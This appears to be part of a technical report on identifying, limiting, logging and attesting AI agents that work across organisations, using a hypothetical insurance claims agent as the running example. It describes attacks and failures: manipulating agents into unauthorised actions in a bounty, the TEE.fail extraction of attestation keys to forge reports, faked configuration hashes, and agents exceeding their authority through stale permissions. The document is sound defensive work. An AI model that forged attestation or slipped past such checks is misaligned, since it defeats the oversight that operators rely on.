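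A decentralised identifier (DID) leads to a document listing the public keys that its owner controls, and some kinds need no central registry. The identifier alone may not show which company owns the agent, but another party can state this in a verifiable credential, a signed statement about the identifier's owner. AGNTCY's *Identity*, the documentation of a project for connecting agents, describes using verifiable credentials to authenticate agents and validate information about them. That information could include the agent's version, provided that somebody the insurer trusts has checked it.

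A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that agents use to find and call one another. Each agent has a card, a file listing its name, provider, address, skills and accepted authentication methods. If the vendor signs the card, the insurer can detect later edits. However, an impostor could copy the whole card with its valid signature, so the insurer must also authenticate the agent by one of the listed methods. The card also gives a version number, which has the same weakness as any product name.

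These schemes can work together. A signed card might describe the agent, a SPIFFE certificate might prove which program is connecting, and an OAuth token might contain its permissions. In a workshop paper, Kalyanasundaram (2026) argues for extending existing identity standards to agents instead of building separate infrastructure. This seems sensible for the insurer, whose systems probably already accept certificates and tokens. But the version problem would remain unless the extensions also covered the agent's configuration.

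### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's involvement matters because other organisations may follow its guidance when they buy or build identity systems. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper for a possible demonstration project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The standards under consideration include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems.

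The paper asks what information is essential to an agent's identity, whether that information should be fixed or change with the task, and whether an identity should depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. An identity could include a configuration hash, but the paper does not propose one. Its first phase focuses on agents inside companies and excludes "external agents from untrusted sources". The insurer's vendor is not exactly untrusted, but the insurer lacks the control over the vendor's agent that the paper expects a company to have.

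Comments closed on 2 April, and the paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference talk by one of its co-authors. Some of the published responses disagree about what an identity should cover:

- SpruceID (2026), a digital identity company, would give each agent a unique identifier and attach its identity and capabilities to the environment in which it runs.
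- astral100 (2026), in *Re*, asked NIST to add decentralised identifiers for agents that work across open networks.
- The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from a trade association, argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence of safe behaviour. It would require a behavioural safety certificate before an agent could act in sensitive settings.

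In an article on NIST's work, the password-manager company 1Password says authentication and authorisation should adapt in real time as an agent's behaviour changes.

NIST's August post drew on the responses and on discussions with companies. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it, instead of using a person's password. It does not cover what should happen to the identifier when the model or prompt changes. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second post in the agent series, was published on 27 October and covers the design of the systems that manage these identities.

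NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments, now on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The centre has released a summary of the responses and plans a practical guide based on working examples. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system for establishing the identity of its own AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

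### A new model with the old key

Suppose that on 14 July the vendor moves the claims agent to a newer model and shortens its system prompt, removing an instruction to compare each repair invoice with the photographs. The harness program file does not change, and its secret key stays where it was.

The next morning the agent asks to pay an inflated invoice. The certificate contains the right name, and the harness proves that it holds the key. The certificate came from the vendor's issuer, is at most an hour old, and hasn't been revoked. Every identity check correctly passes, because the request did come from the vendor's claims agent. But the agent tested in March compared invoices with photographs, and the identity checks don't show whether this one still does.

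Stricter versions of the same checks would not show that the agent is the one that was tested. A certificate that lasted five minutes would contain the same name, and signing each payment separately would only give stronger proof that the vendor's agent had requested it. One reader of the NIST post similarly noted that an agent can change tools during a task while its key stays the same.

The certificate can also change when the agent has not, because the vendor replaces old keys on schedule. An insurer that treated a new key as a sign of a new agent would repeat its tests unnecessarily after every replacement and still miss the change on 14 July.

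### One identity for the agent or one for each version

The simplest policy is to give the agent one identity for as long as the vendor offers it. The insurer can attach permissions to that identity, follow its actions through years of logs and block every version at once in an emergency. DataRobot takes roughly this view, defining an agent's identity as a stable principal (an entity that can hold permissions) with a clear owner and an off switch. Dock, which sells identity software, likewise treats model and prompt changes as part of wider lifecycle management, separate from identity management. However, a changed agent keeps every permission granted to the old one.

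Alternatively, the vendor could issue a new identity for each configuration. The agent might be "claims-agent/3.2" in March and "claims-agent/3.3" after the July change, and the payment system would refuse the new name until the insurer had approved it. The insurer would no longer depend on the vendor's announcements to learn about changes. If somebody found a security flaw in an old version, that version could also lose its access without affecting the new one.

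This policy soon becomes burdensome. A vendor that edited the prompt weekly and the harness monthly would create about 64 identities a year for one agent. The insurer would have to move the permissions to each new identity and link the names in its logs, and an urgent security fix might wait for approval while the flawed version kept working. The companies would also need to exempt routine changes to memory, or every claim would produce a new identity.

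A separate identity for each version would also miss changes the vendor did not know about. If the model's host replaced the weights without changing the model's name, the vendor would have no reason to issue a new identity. A dishonest vendor could also keep using the old identity after changing the agent.

Even a single version may have many running copies. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that two IETF groups discussed this at a joint session because existing standards have not always distinguished a piece of software from its running instances. Sharif would give every running instance its own identity and treat the code and model it runs as a separate question. If the vendor introduced the July change gradually, instance identities would help the insurer find out which copies had handled which claims, but they would show each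 copy's configuration only if the vendor had also recorded it.

For the insurer, the best arrangement is probably to give the agent a lasting identity and a separate, short-lived statement of its configuration. The agent would remain "claims-agent", and its token would also contain a hash of the configuration part of the current baseline record. The payment system would accept the March hash. If it received an unfamiliar hash, it could still let the agent look up policies but send every payment to a human assessor until the insurer had tested the change. The logs would stay continuous, and an agent with a new prompt would not automatically be allowed to pay claims.

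The same arrangement could accommodate the Box Commons' demand for evidence of safe behaviour if test results were a condition of access rather than part of the agent's identity. The insurer could then withdraw a permission and still know which agent had held it. If the results were part of the identity, the agent would lose its name whenever a certificate lapsed, and investigators would still need that name to trace its earlier payments.

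This arrangement requires both companies to agree on the format of the statement, and the insurer must check it as well as the certificate. The statement is more useful if the vendor calculates the hash automatically from the prompt, tool definitions and settings that the harness has loaded than if an employee copies it from the last release and might forget to update it. The entry for a model on another company's servers would still be "declared", as it is in the baseline record.

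## Limiting and recording what the agent does

To restrict a changed agent to policy lookups, the insurer must already have defined what the agent may do and have software that enforces the definition. The definition comes from delegation, in which a person or organisation with authority over a task gives part of it to an agent within stated limits.

### Granting authority for a task

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of delegation that lets a service confirm that an AI agent sent a request, that the agent is acting for a particular user, and that the user gave it the necessary permissions. The design uses three tokens. One identifies the user, as in an ordinary website login, and another identifies the agent and can list its capabilities. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, which refers to the other two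 and contains the agent's limits and an expiry time. The insurer's claims manager might sign a delegation token that lets the agent pay motor claims of up to $2,000 until 30 June, when the baseline record expires.

The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect. An OAuth authorisation server can issue an access token that names both the person who delegated the authority, in a field called "sub", and the agent, in a field called "act". *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends this over impersonation, in which the agent uses a person's account. If the claims agent logged in as the claims manager, the payment log would contain only her name, and nobody could later tell her payments from the agent's.

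South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "handle hail claims", from limits on resources, such as read access to the policy database. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because resources are easy to list. Instructions in plain language are more flexible, but a model may misread them or an attacker may get it to ignore them, so South and colleagues would not rely on them alone. They suggest having a model translate a person's instructions into formal rules for that person to review. The claims agent's system prompt contains a plain-language limit, "Refer any claim above $2,000". A limit in the insurer's payment system would remain even if the vendor edited this one out of the prompt.

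A limit can also be in the policy but missing from the token. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a token for sending mail in general, so the mail service would accept the token and deliver the summary to Bob as well. To prevent this, the controls must allow only what the policy permits, which Zhou and Zhang write as α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. P is the approved policy, ⟦P⟧ is what it permits, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, E gives the effects that those controls allow, and α translates the effects into the policy's terms. A token for "payments" would break this condition unless the payment system applied the $2,000 limit itself.

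### Passing authority to another agent

When one agent hands work to another, it should pass on only the permissions the task needs. For example, the claims agent might send a repair invoice to a specialist agent that another company runs. The specialist only has to read the invoice and return an opinion, so it should not receive the claims agent's permission to make payments.

The OpenID Foundation's white paper describes two ways for the claims agent to give the specialist a weaker token. With OAuth token exchange, the claims agent requests the weaker token from the authorisation server. The server can apply the insurer's current policy each time and can easily withdraw the token, but every handoff has to wait for the server. With the token formats Macaroons and Biscuits, the claims agent adds restrictions to its own token without contacting the server, and cryptography prevents later holders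 from removing them. This is faster, but if the insurer withdraws the claims agent's permission, it cannot immediately cancel the weaker tokens that other agents already hold.

OAuth does not yet fully record how one agent passes authority to another. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the "act" field can list every agent in a chain but not the limits that applied at each step. The authorisation server also writes the list without confirmation from the agent that passed on the authority. Their draft would add a field for the missing information. In another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that OAuth has no consistent way to represent agents that act for users across organisations. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly finds that OAuth handles one handoff well, but that authority can no longer be reliably traced to its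 source once agents delegate onward.

Agents can together exceed what a user has allowed even when each stays within its own permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that asks two other agents to buy one each, so the user ends up with two. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, prevents this by subtracting whatever an agent hands over from that agent's own budget. An early version let an agent increase its budget by handing over a negative amount.

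*TrustBound* (2026) requires a coordinator to reserve an allowance before work starts. If an agent has reserved $300 of a $500 travel budget and the coordinator then retires that allowance, the $300 stays reserved because the agent may already have spent it.

### Checking permission at each action

Many systems check an agent's permission when it logs in and then rely on the result for the rest of the session. Reid and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days, and partway through, the manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. Because the seller is another company,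 the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

Every component worked roughly as designed. The access system had the correct spending limit when the agent closed the deal, but no component checked it. A fresh check at that moment would have stopped the purchase. A token that expired every hour would also have stopped it, provided that the token contained the spending limit and the seller required a valid token, because the agent would have needed a new one to close the deal.

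Reid and colleagues propose that the agent seek confirmation before it commits to a final deal, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. The cooling-off period is a useful backstop, but the confirmation happens only if the agent asks for it. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of enterprise agents covering 6,246 runs, agents that broke the rules had usually acted before reading the relevant policy or never reached it, and had rarely misjudged evidence they had read. Two of the tested systems requested protected data before or alongside the policy lookup in about 46% of runs. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) lists expired instructions that still seem to apply among the situations that lead agents to exceed their authority, which closely matches the case of the procurement agent's $20,000.

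Putting the check outside the agent is therefore safer. Before releasing any money for the $1,450 hail claim, the insurer's payment system could do the following.

1. It confirms that the agent's permission is still active and covers payments.
2. It looks up the claim in the insurer's own database and confirms that the claim is open and the payee is correct. It does not rely on details that the agent supplies. *TrustBound* applies a similar rule to purchases and rejects a signed $200 checkout that arrives with a separate statement giving the price as $1.
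3. It adds the $1,450 to any earlier payments on the same claim and compares the total with the $2,000 limit. Otherwise the agent could pay a $3,000 claim in two parts.
4. It reserves $1,450 from the agent's monthly budget. The comparison and the reservation must happen as one indivisible step, or two requests could both use the last of the money.
5. It makes the payment if every check passes, and otherwise refuses or sends the claim to an assessor. If the system cannot complete a check, it refuses.

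A dropped connection complicates this, because the agent may request the payment, receive no answer and try again. A payment system can recognise the repeat if both requests have the same identifier. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout, for example by splitting the request, and the new requests will not match the old one. The insurer should keep the first $1,450 reserved until it knows whether the payment went through. Withdrawing the agent's permission would block another attempt but would not cancel a request already on its way to the bank.

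*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured a check of this kind, the Open Agent Passport, which took a median of 53 milliseconds. Uchibeke, who works for APort Technologies, also offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could manipulate an agent into unauthorised actions. Participants succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The zero follows largely from the design, because separate software blocks the action even if an attacker persuades the model. It shows that attackers did not get around the check, but it is not evidence that the model became harder to persuade.

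Uchibeke's check runs in the harness. If the vendor runs the harness, the insurer relies on the vendor to install the check and leave it switched on. A check in the insurer's own payment system avoids this.

Asking a person to approve every action would be slower and not necessarily safer. The OpenID Foundation's white paper describes an advertising agent that makes hundreds of budget changes in a few seconds, and warns that people soon approve such requests without reading them. It is better to decide routine cases by rule and ask a person about unusual ones. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent may propose payments throughout a session, but each payment needs its own one-time permission. When the agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier, a manager can approve that payment without raising the agent's limits for the next one.

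### Whether strict limits can replace sameness

With limits like these, the insurer might not need to know which model is running. The payment system would refuse a $5,000 payment whether the request came from the agent tested in March, an updated version, a cheap substitute or an agent under an attacker's control. South and colleagues make this argument for resource permissions, which restrict the harm an agent can do even if its model is "tricked or misaligned".

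The insurer can test its own payment rules whenever it likes, without waiting for evidence from the vendor. The rules stay the same unless the insurer changes them, and they still work if the vendor updates the agent without announcing it. The insurer can calculate the most it could lose, because the agent can never pay out more than its monthly budget.

Rules can prevent some poor decisions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each proposed action against formal rules and blocks any that break them. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that the monitor raised the share of successful trials from 58% to 98% on six selected airline and retail tasks. Much of what an organisation wants from an agent can apparently be written as rules, at least in tasks like these.

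Limits on what an agent may do don't stop actions that are permitted but wrong. After the vendor's July update, the agent no longer compares invoices with photographs. A garage sends an invoice for $1,450, although the photographs show only about $600 of damage. The claim is open, the payee is correct, and the amount is below $2,000 and within the budget, so every check passes and the insurer overpays by about $850. Uchibeke acknowledges that the Open Agent Passport does not protect against unintended side effects of actions within the authorised scope.

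A spending cap would not catch the problem either. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 claims a month and pays an average of $900, or about $900,000 in total. At the March error rate of 1%, it wrongly pays ten claims, worth $9,000. If the rate rises to 5%, the loss is $45,000. The monthly budget has to be above $900,000, with some room for months with bad weather, so an extra $36,000 of wrong payments would probably go unnoticed. A budget low enough to make the error rate unimportant would also block most valid claims.

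The insurer could respond by adding rules, and some would be easy to enforce. For example, a payment system could require a record of a manager's approval or the customer's consent for refunds that need them. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore seems too pessimistic in arguing that standard authorisation cannot detect when a refund within an agent's limit still needed such approval or consent. It is much harder to write a rule for deciding whether a photograph of a dented bonnet supports a particular repair bill. That takes judgement, which is why the insurer uses a language model instead of relying on rules alone.

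Limits also do little about things the agent fails to do. A changed agent might keep asking honest claimants for documents they have already sent. This would harm the claimants, but no spending limit would stop it because the agent would be paying out less than before. A cap on payments also does not restrict the agent's other tools. The agent could still email a claimant to promise $8,000, and the insurer might find the promise hard to withdraw.

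*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes authorisation, which limits what an agent may do, from alignment, which concerns what it will try to do. The more harm the limits rule out, the less it matters whether the agent is the one that was tested. If the agent could only draft recommendations for an assessor, the insurer could tolerate considerable uncertainty about the model, as long as the assessor checked the recommendations properly. If the agent pays 1,000 claims a month by itself, the error rate still matters, and so does evidence that the March figure applies. The insurer could also make the agent's permissions depend on its monitored behaviour, as *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes.

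### Records that both organisations sign

When the insurer discovers the overpayment, it will want to know what the agent requested and why. The vendor has a log, but it also has a stake in what the log contains.

A common way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which every entry includes a hash of the previous one. If somebody edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. But the vendor could rewrite the entry and recalculate every later hash, and nobody could detect the change unless somebody else already held a copy of one of the original later hashes. A hash chain also cannot detect events that the harness left out or made up when it wrote the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none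 of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

Signatures don't solve this if the vendor makes all of them. *Notarized Agents* (2026) finds that in several proposed schemes for signed receipts, the organisation that runs the agent also controls the signing key. It proposes that the party receiving the request sign instead. *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) proposes that both parties sign. For the hail claim, the exchange would go as follows.

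1. The vendor signs a request naming the insurer, the claim, the payee and the amount. The request includes a random number and a period of validity, so that nobody can reuse it later.
2. The insurer verifies the vendor's identity and checks the request against its rules at the point where the payment would take effect.
3. The insurer signs a record containing a hash of the request, a hash of the rules then in force, the result of every rule and the outcome.
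4. Each company signs an acknowledgement that it has received the other's record. This does not mean that it agrees with the contents.

The vendor can't later deny having requested $1,450, and the insurer can't claim to have refused the request. The record includes a hash of the full set of rules and must give a result for each rule, so anyone who has the rules can see whether the insurer left out an unfavourable result. The companies record refusals the same way as payments. If the agent had asked for $5,000, the vendor would hold signed proof that the insurer refused, and the insurer would hold signed proof of the attempt.

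If the insurer receives the request but never signs a response, the vendor can register its request with a third party and mark it as timed out. This is weaker evidence than a complete exchange, but it shows that the vendor tried to complete one. If one company cannot produce signatures, the other may continue if a policy allows it, but it must mark the record as reduced assurance. Mih's proposal is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard, and it does not yet define the message format. It also assumes that each company has reliably established which keys belong to the other.

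Two signatures bind the insurer and the vendor to each other, but an auditor or a court might worry that they had rewritten the record together. They can anchor the record by giving a hash of it to an outside party when they create it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) compares several ways to do this. For a company's internal audits, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. Two companies that have agreed on a neutral party can use a timestamping service or a transparency log, which is a list that others can inspect and that its operator can only add to. A public blockchain is worthwhile when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. The insurer and its vendor already have a contract, so they could name a transparency log in it and avoid the extra expense of a blockchain.

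Anchoring makes later changes detectable, but it does not reveal an event that both logs leave out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains that showing an agent exceeded its authority requires one authenticated action and a complete list of the permissions in force, while showing that it never did so requires independent records that would have revealed any violation. The insurer has such records for payments, because every payment passes through its own system, but not for what happens to claimants' data on the vendor's machines.

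### When a claim needs outside evidence

Two-party records take effort, and many questions do not need them. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, propose three conditions for deciding when a claim about an agent needs evidence that works across organisations. All three must hold for the same claim:

- Whether the claim is valid depends on evidence or authority that more than one organisation controls.
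- At least one party must rely on the claim without letting the organisation that made it control both the claim and the evidence.
- The parties must still be able to check or settle the claim after something goes wrong, such as a withdrawn permission, a system failure, conflicting records or a dispute.

The insurer's log is enough to check whether its payment system applied its own $2,000 limit, because that is an internal matter. If the vendor later disputed a payment and wanted proof that the limit had worked, that would be a separate claim and could meet all three conditions. Li and Xia apply the test to a particular claim and the party relying on it, because the same log may be adequate for one purpose but not another.

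The claim that the agent compared the invoice with the photographs before requesting payment meets all three conditions. The insurer holds the photographs, but the record of the comparison is on the vendor's machines. The insurer has to rely on the comparison, and the two companies may disagree about it months later. If the vendor supplies a signed record that the comparison took place, Li and Xia would distinguish six questions about it.

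| Property | Question about the vendor's record |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did the vendor issue it? |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed it since? |
| Semantic conformance | Does it follow the agreed format, and do both companies mean the same thing by "compared"? |
| Policy acceptability | Do the insurer's rules accept this kind of record for this purpose? |
| Sufficiency | Is it enough to support the decision, given what is missing or disputed? |
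| Legal effect | What follows from it under the contract or the law, such as who bears the loss? |

A valid signature proves who made a record and helps show that it hasn't been altered, but it doesn't prove that the record is true. The same applies to a signed component list. An attacker who controlled the harness could produce a validly signed record of a comparison that never happened. Li and Xia call this evidence laundering, because the signature makes a false record look trustworthy.

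Even a true record may be insufficient, for example if the agent compared the invoice with one photograph and ignored three others. The signature also does not determine the record's legal effect. The contract might make the vendor responsible for the overpayment even if its record is accurate, or leave the loss with the insurer even if the record is false.

Li and Xia therefore require some basis for trust beyond the issuer's own signature, in proportion to what is at stake. This could be evidence from another party, a procedure for challenging the record, or an assessment that states who examined what and with what limitations. They work through three scenarios on paper and propose a way to evaluate future implementations, but they have not tested one. The insurer can still easily apply the requirement to the claims agent, because it has the invoices and photographs. Each month it can ask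 an assessor to check a random sample of the vendor's records against these and see how often the records are right.

The insurer cannot check the vendor's statements about the agent's configuration in this way. To check those, it would need evidence from the machine running the agent or from the agent's behaviour.

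## Checking which software and model are running

A hash of the agent's configuration would have shown that the configuration changed when the vendor shortened the prompt on 14 July, provided the hash was correct. But the harness calculates that hash on a machine the vendor controls, and an administrator there could make it keep sending the March value. Remote attestation gives the insurer a signed report of the software running on a machine, and another party can check that report. Its usefulness depends on what measures the software, what signs the result and which parts of the agent the report covers.

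### Remote attestation step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of the process. It describes three main roles. The attester is the machine or program that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares this evidence with the values it expects. The relying party, here the insurer, uses the verifier's result to decide what to allow. The insurer can also act as the verifier or appoint another company to do so.

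Suppose for now that the vendor runs the whole agent on one machine, including its own copy of an openly published model. When the agent asks to pay $1,450 on the hail claim, the check could go like this.

1. **Measure.** When the machine started, code in read-only memory hashed the program that loads the operating system, and only then ran it. That program hashed the operating system, which hashed the harness. The harness hashed the weights, the prompt template and the tool definitions as it loaded them.
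2. **Sign.** The insurer sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. A protected part of the machine signs the hashes and the nonce with an attestation key, which the hardware's maker has certified.
3. **Send.** The harness sends the signed report to the verifier. A recording of an earlier report would fail, because it would contain a different nonce.
4. **Compare.** The verifier checks the signature, the maker's certificate and the nonce, and compares each hash with the baseline record.
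5. **Decide.** If everything matches, the payment goes on to the insurer's ordinary checks. If the hash of the prompt template is unfamiliar, the insurer sends the payment to an assessor.

The chain of hashes works only if each layer records a hash of the next layer before starting it and cannot alter the record about itself. The chain also has to cover any prompt that the harness downloads after starting, so the insurer, or a tester it trusts, has to examine the harness once and confirm that it records a hash of everything it loads.

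The report must also come from the machine that made the request. Otherwise the vendor could keep an unchanged March copy of the agent to answer the insurer's challenges while a different copy handled the claims. One remedy is for the protected machine to create the key that signs payment requests and include the public half in its report. The insurer then knows that requests signed with that key come from the software described in the report.

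A nonce proves only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may sign values it collected long before, such as when it last started, and that its state can change immediately after it signs. The insurer can leave less time for such changes by asking for a new report before each payment. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026), an individual's draft that expired in October, recommends accepting a report for at most 300 seconds. A newer report helps only if the harness hashes the prompt again each time, instead of repeating the value from start-up.

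Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to arrange the roles. In the passport model, the vendor sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to any customer. In the background-check model, the insurer receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its own choice. A vendor with fifty customers would probably prefer the passport model, because it would reveal its configuration to one company instead of fifty. The insurer would then need to know the verifier's rules, because a verifier that accepted any prompt the vendor had approved would also have accepted the July prompt.

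*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a standard format for the evidence and the result. An Entity Attestation Token is a signed set of claims about a device or a piece of software. A simple one contains a nonce, a serial number, a number identifying the maker, and the name and version of the software. Other fields hold measurements or show whether debugging is switched on, which matters because debugging access may let someone alter a program after the machine has measured it. No field is compulsory, so the insurer and the vendor have to agree on a profile, a list of the claims that each token must contain. The profile should require hashes, because a software version is only a name the vendor chooses.

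The check can result in partial trust. Lundblade and colleagues give the example of a relying party that partly trusts a device and lets it make payments only up to a limit. The insurer could set the limit at $2,000 after a full match and at $200 if the report was an hour old.

### What a report from the host assumes, and what a report from hardware assumes

The token format does not show how hard a report is to forge. According to Lundblade and colleagues, some implementations keep the signing key in components that strongly resist attack, while others rely on simple software defences.

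In the simplest design, an ordinary program on the host reads the agent's configuration and signs what it finds. This catches an engineer who edits the prompt and forgets to tell the insurer, and an intruder who can change the prompt file but not the reporting program. But an administrator who replaces the reporting program or copies its key can keep sending the insurer the March hashes after the agent has changed.

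A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign reports of the code loaded into it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how two such systems work together. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) encrypts a whole virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds, and detects tampering with it. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. The host can still start the wrong software, but the hardware would then sign a report containing a different measurement of the code.

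These protections depend on certain conditions. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large models, assumes that the attacker controls the host, including its disks and other virtual machines, and that Intel and NVIDIA have built their hardware correctly. The GPU needs its own report because the protected virtual machine does not, by default, trust a GPU attached by the host. A verifier that checked only the processor's report could miss a GPU running outside confidential mode.

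| | Report from the host's own software | Report signed by a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Where the signing key is | Somewhere the host's administrators can reach | In hardware designed to keep it from them |
| What the insurer has to trust | The host and everyone with full control of its machines | The chip makers, the measured software and the physical security of the machine |
| Changes it can reveal | Mistakes, and changes by people who cannot alter the reporting program | Those, and changes by the host's administrators |

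Even with a TEE, the insurer has to trust the measured software, because a matching hash proves that a known program is running but doesn't prove that the program is free of flaws. The insurer also has to know where the expected hashes came from. If the vendor supplies them after the tests, they may describe a different build from the one tested in March. An independent tester can avoid this by calculating the hashes from the copy it tests.

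Ristea and Mavroudis consider attestation one of two ways to reliably tie a safety claim to one configuration. The provider commits to the weights and settings when it starts the service and signs each answer with a key tied to the attested hardware. Any change to the committed configuration then produces a different report, even if the provider has tuned the new version to give the same answers as the old one. They add that this fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system, as it would if the insurer accepted the provider's own certificate instead of the chip maker's.

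### The cost and availability of attested models

Until recently, many operators could reasonably object that protected hardware made large models too slow. Measurements from 2026 weaken this objection, although they vary widely.

| Source | Hardware and model | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1–3% less output with well-chosen settings |
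| Wang and colleagues | One NVIDIA H100 GPU, models of 7 and 30 billion parameters | 22% and 28% longer wait for the first word; 15% and 17% less output |
| *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* | NVIDIA's confidential computing, models of 8 and 70 billion parameters | Under 7% for the smaller model, near zero for the larger |

Asad and Grunseid traced most of the slowdown to communication between the main processor and the GPU. The hardware has to encrypt this traffic, so each instruction to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a small test program that sent about 181 separate instructions for each step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When the program bundled the instructions, the protection made each step only 4% longer. Standard serving software without such changes produced 30–40% less output in some configurations. The two researchers work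 at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown, but their method was careful. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, changing only the protection. They did not measure how long the machine takes to start or to produce a report.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented machine in Google's cloud. They report output losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the protected machine's output. Dividing by the ordinary machine's output gives the 15% and 17% in the table. Their larger model lost more output than the smaller one, whereas the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports almost no performance loss for larger models. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on a third type of GPU that the loss shrinks as the inputs and the number of simultaneous requests grow. Wang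 and colleagues did not examine where the delays arose, so the disagreement remains unexplained, and a vendor would have to measure its own workload. For an agent that handles 1,000 claims a month, even a 28% longer wait for each reply would hardly matter.

Availability is a bigger constraint than speed. Wang and colleagues cite Google's documentation, which limits this kind of protection to one machine type with a single H100. Their 30-billion-parameter model ran on it, but much larger models need several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid show, on their own hardware, that eight protected GPUs can work together. Ristea and Mavroudis, writing in May 2026, thought that attestation at commercial scale still required a great deal of engineering and a key-management system that did not yet exist for AI. Attestation also needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. The insurer can require a vendor to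 cooperate by contract, but the vendor may have little influence over the company whose model it calls.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on protected hardware that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. They could then also defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection. Someone with such a key can sign a report that passes every check while the agent runs without protection.

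The attack requires physical access to the server, as SecurityWeek notes. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, explains that both companies consider such physical attacks outside the protection they offer. The insurer therefore has to ask who can open the server. If the vendor owns the machine, the vendor is both the party being checked and the one best placed to carry out the attack. If the vendor rents the machine from a large cloud company, the vendor's staff cannot easily reach the hardware, and the cloud company has little to gain from altering an insurance agent. A suitable precaution, described by Birkholz and colleagues, is to accept reports only from particular known devices instead of from every device a manufacturer has certified.

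### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

Attestation is one of several checks that a relying party would use together. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (November 2026), Nguyen and Husain measured how much each check adds. They simulated eight universities, each with five agents for admissions, financial aid, student records, advice and contact with other universities. Software outside the agents' models performed four checks. The identity check required a signature made with the agent's key, and the trust check required a valid certificate from the agent's own organisation. The attestation check compared the running model, one tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values. The policy check applied rules to each database read or write. A signed log recorded allowed actions but did not block any.

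Nguyen and Husain designed 14 attacks and ran them on two of the eight universities. They gave each attack five different wordings and ran every wording three times on each of five models, for 75 trials per attack, but left out a few trials that had technical problems. Five other runs of language models judged by majority vote whether the attack had failed. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the attack failed.

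| Attack | No checks | All four checks | Check aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20 | 100 | Identity |
| Certificate that nobody can verify | 53 | 100 | Trust |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37 | 100 | Trust |
| Expired certificate | 54 | 100 | Trust |
| Certificate from the wrong organisation's issuer | 75 | 100 | Trust |
| Replaced model | 0 | 100 | Attestation |
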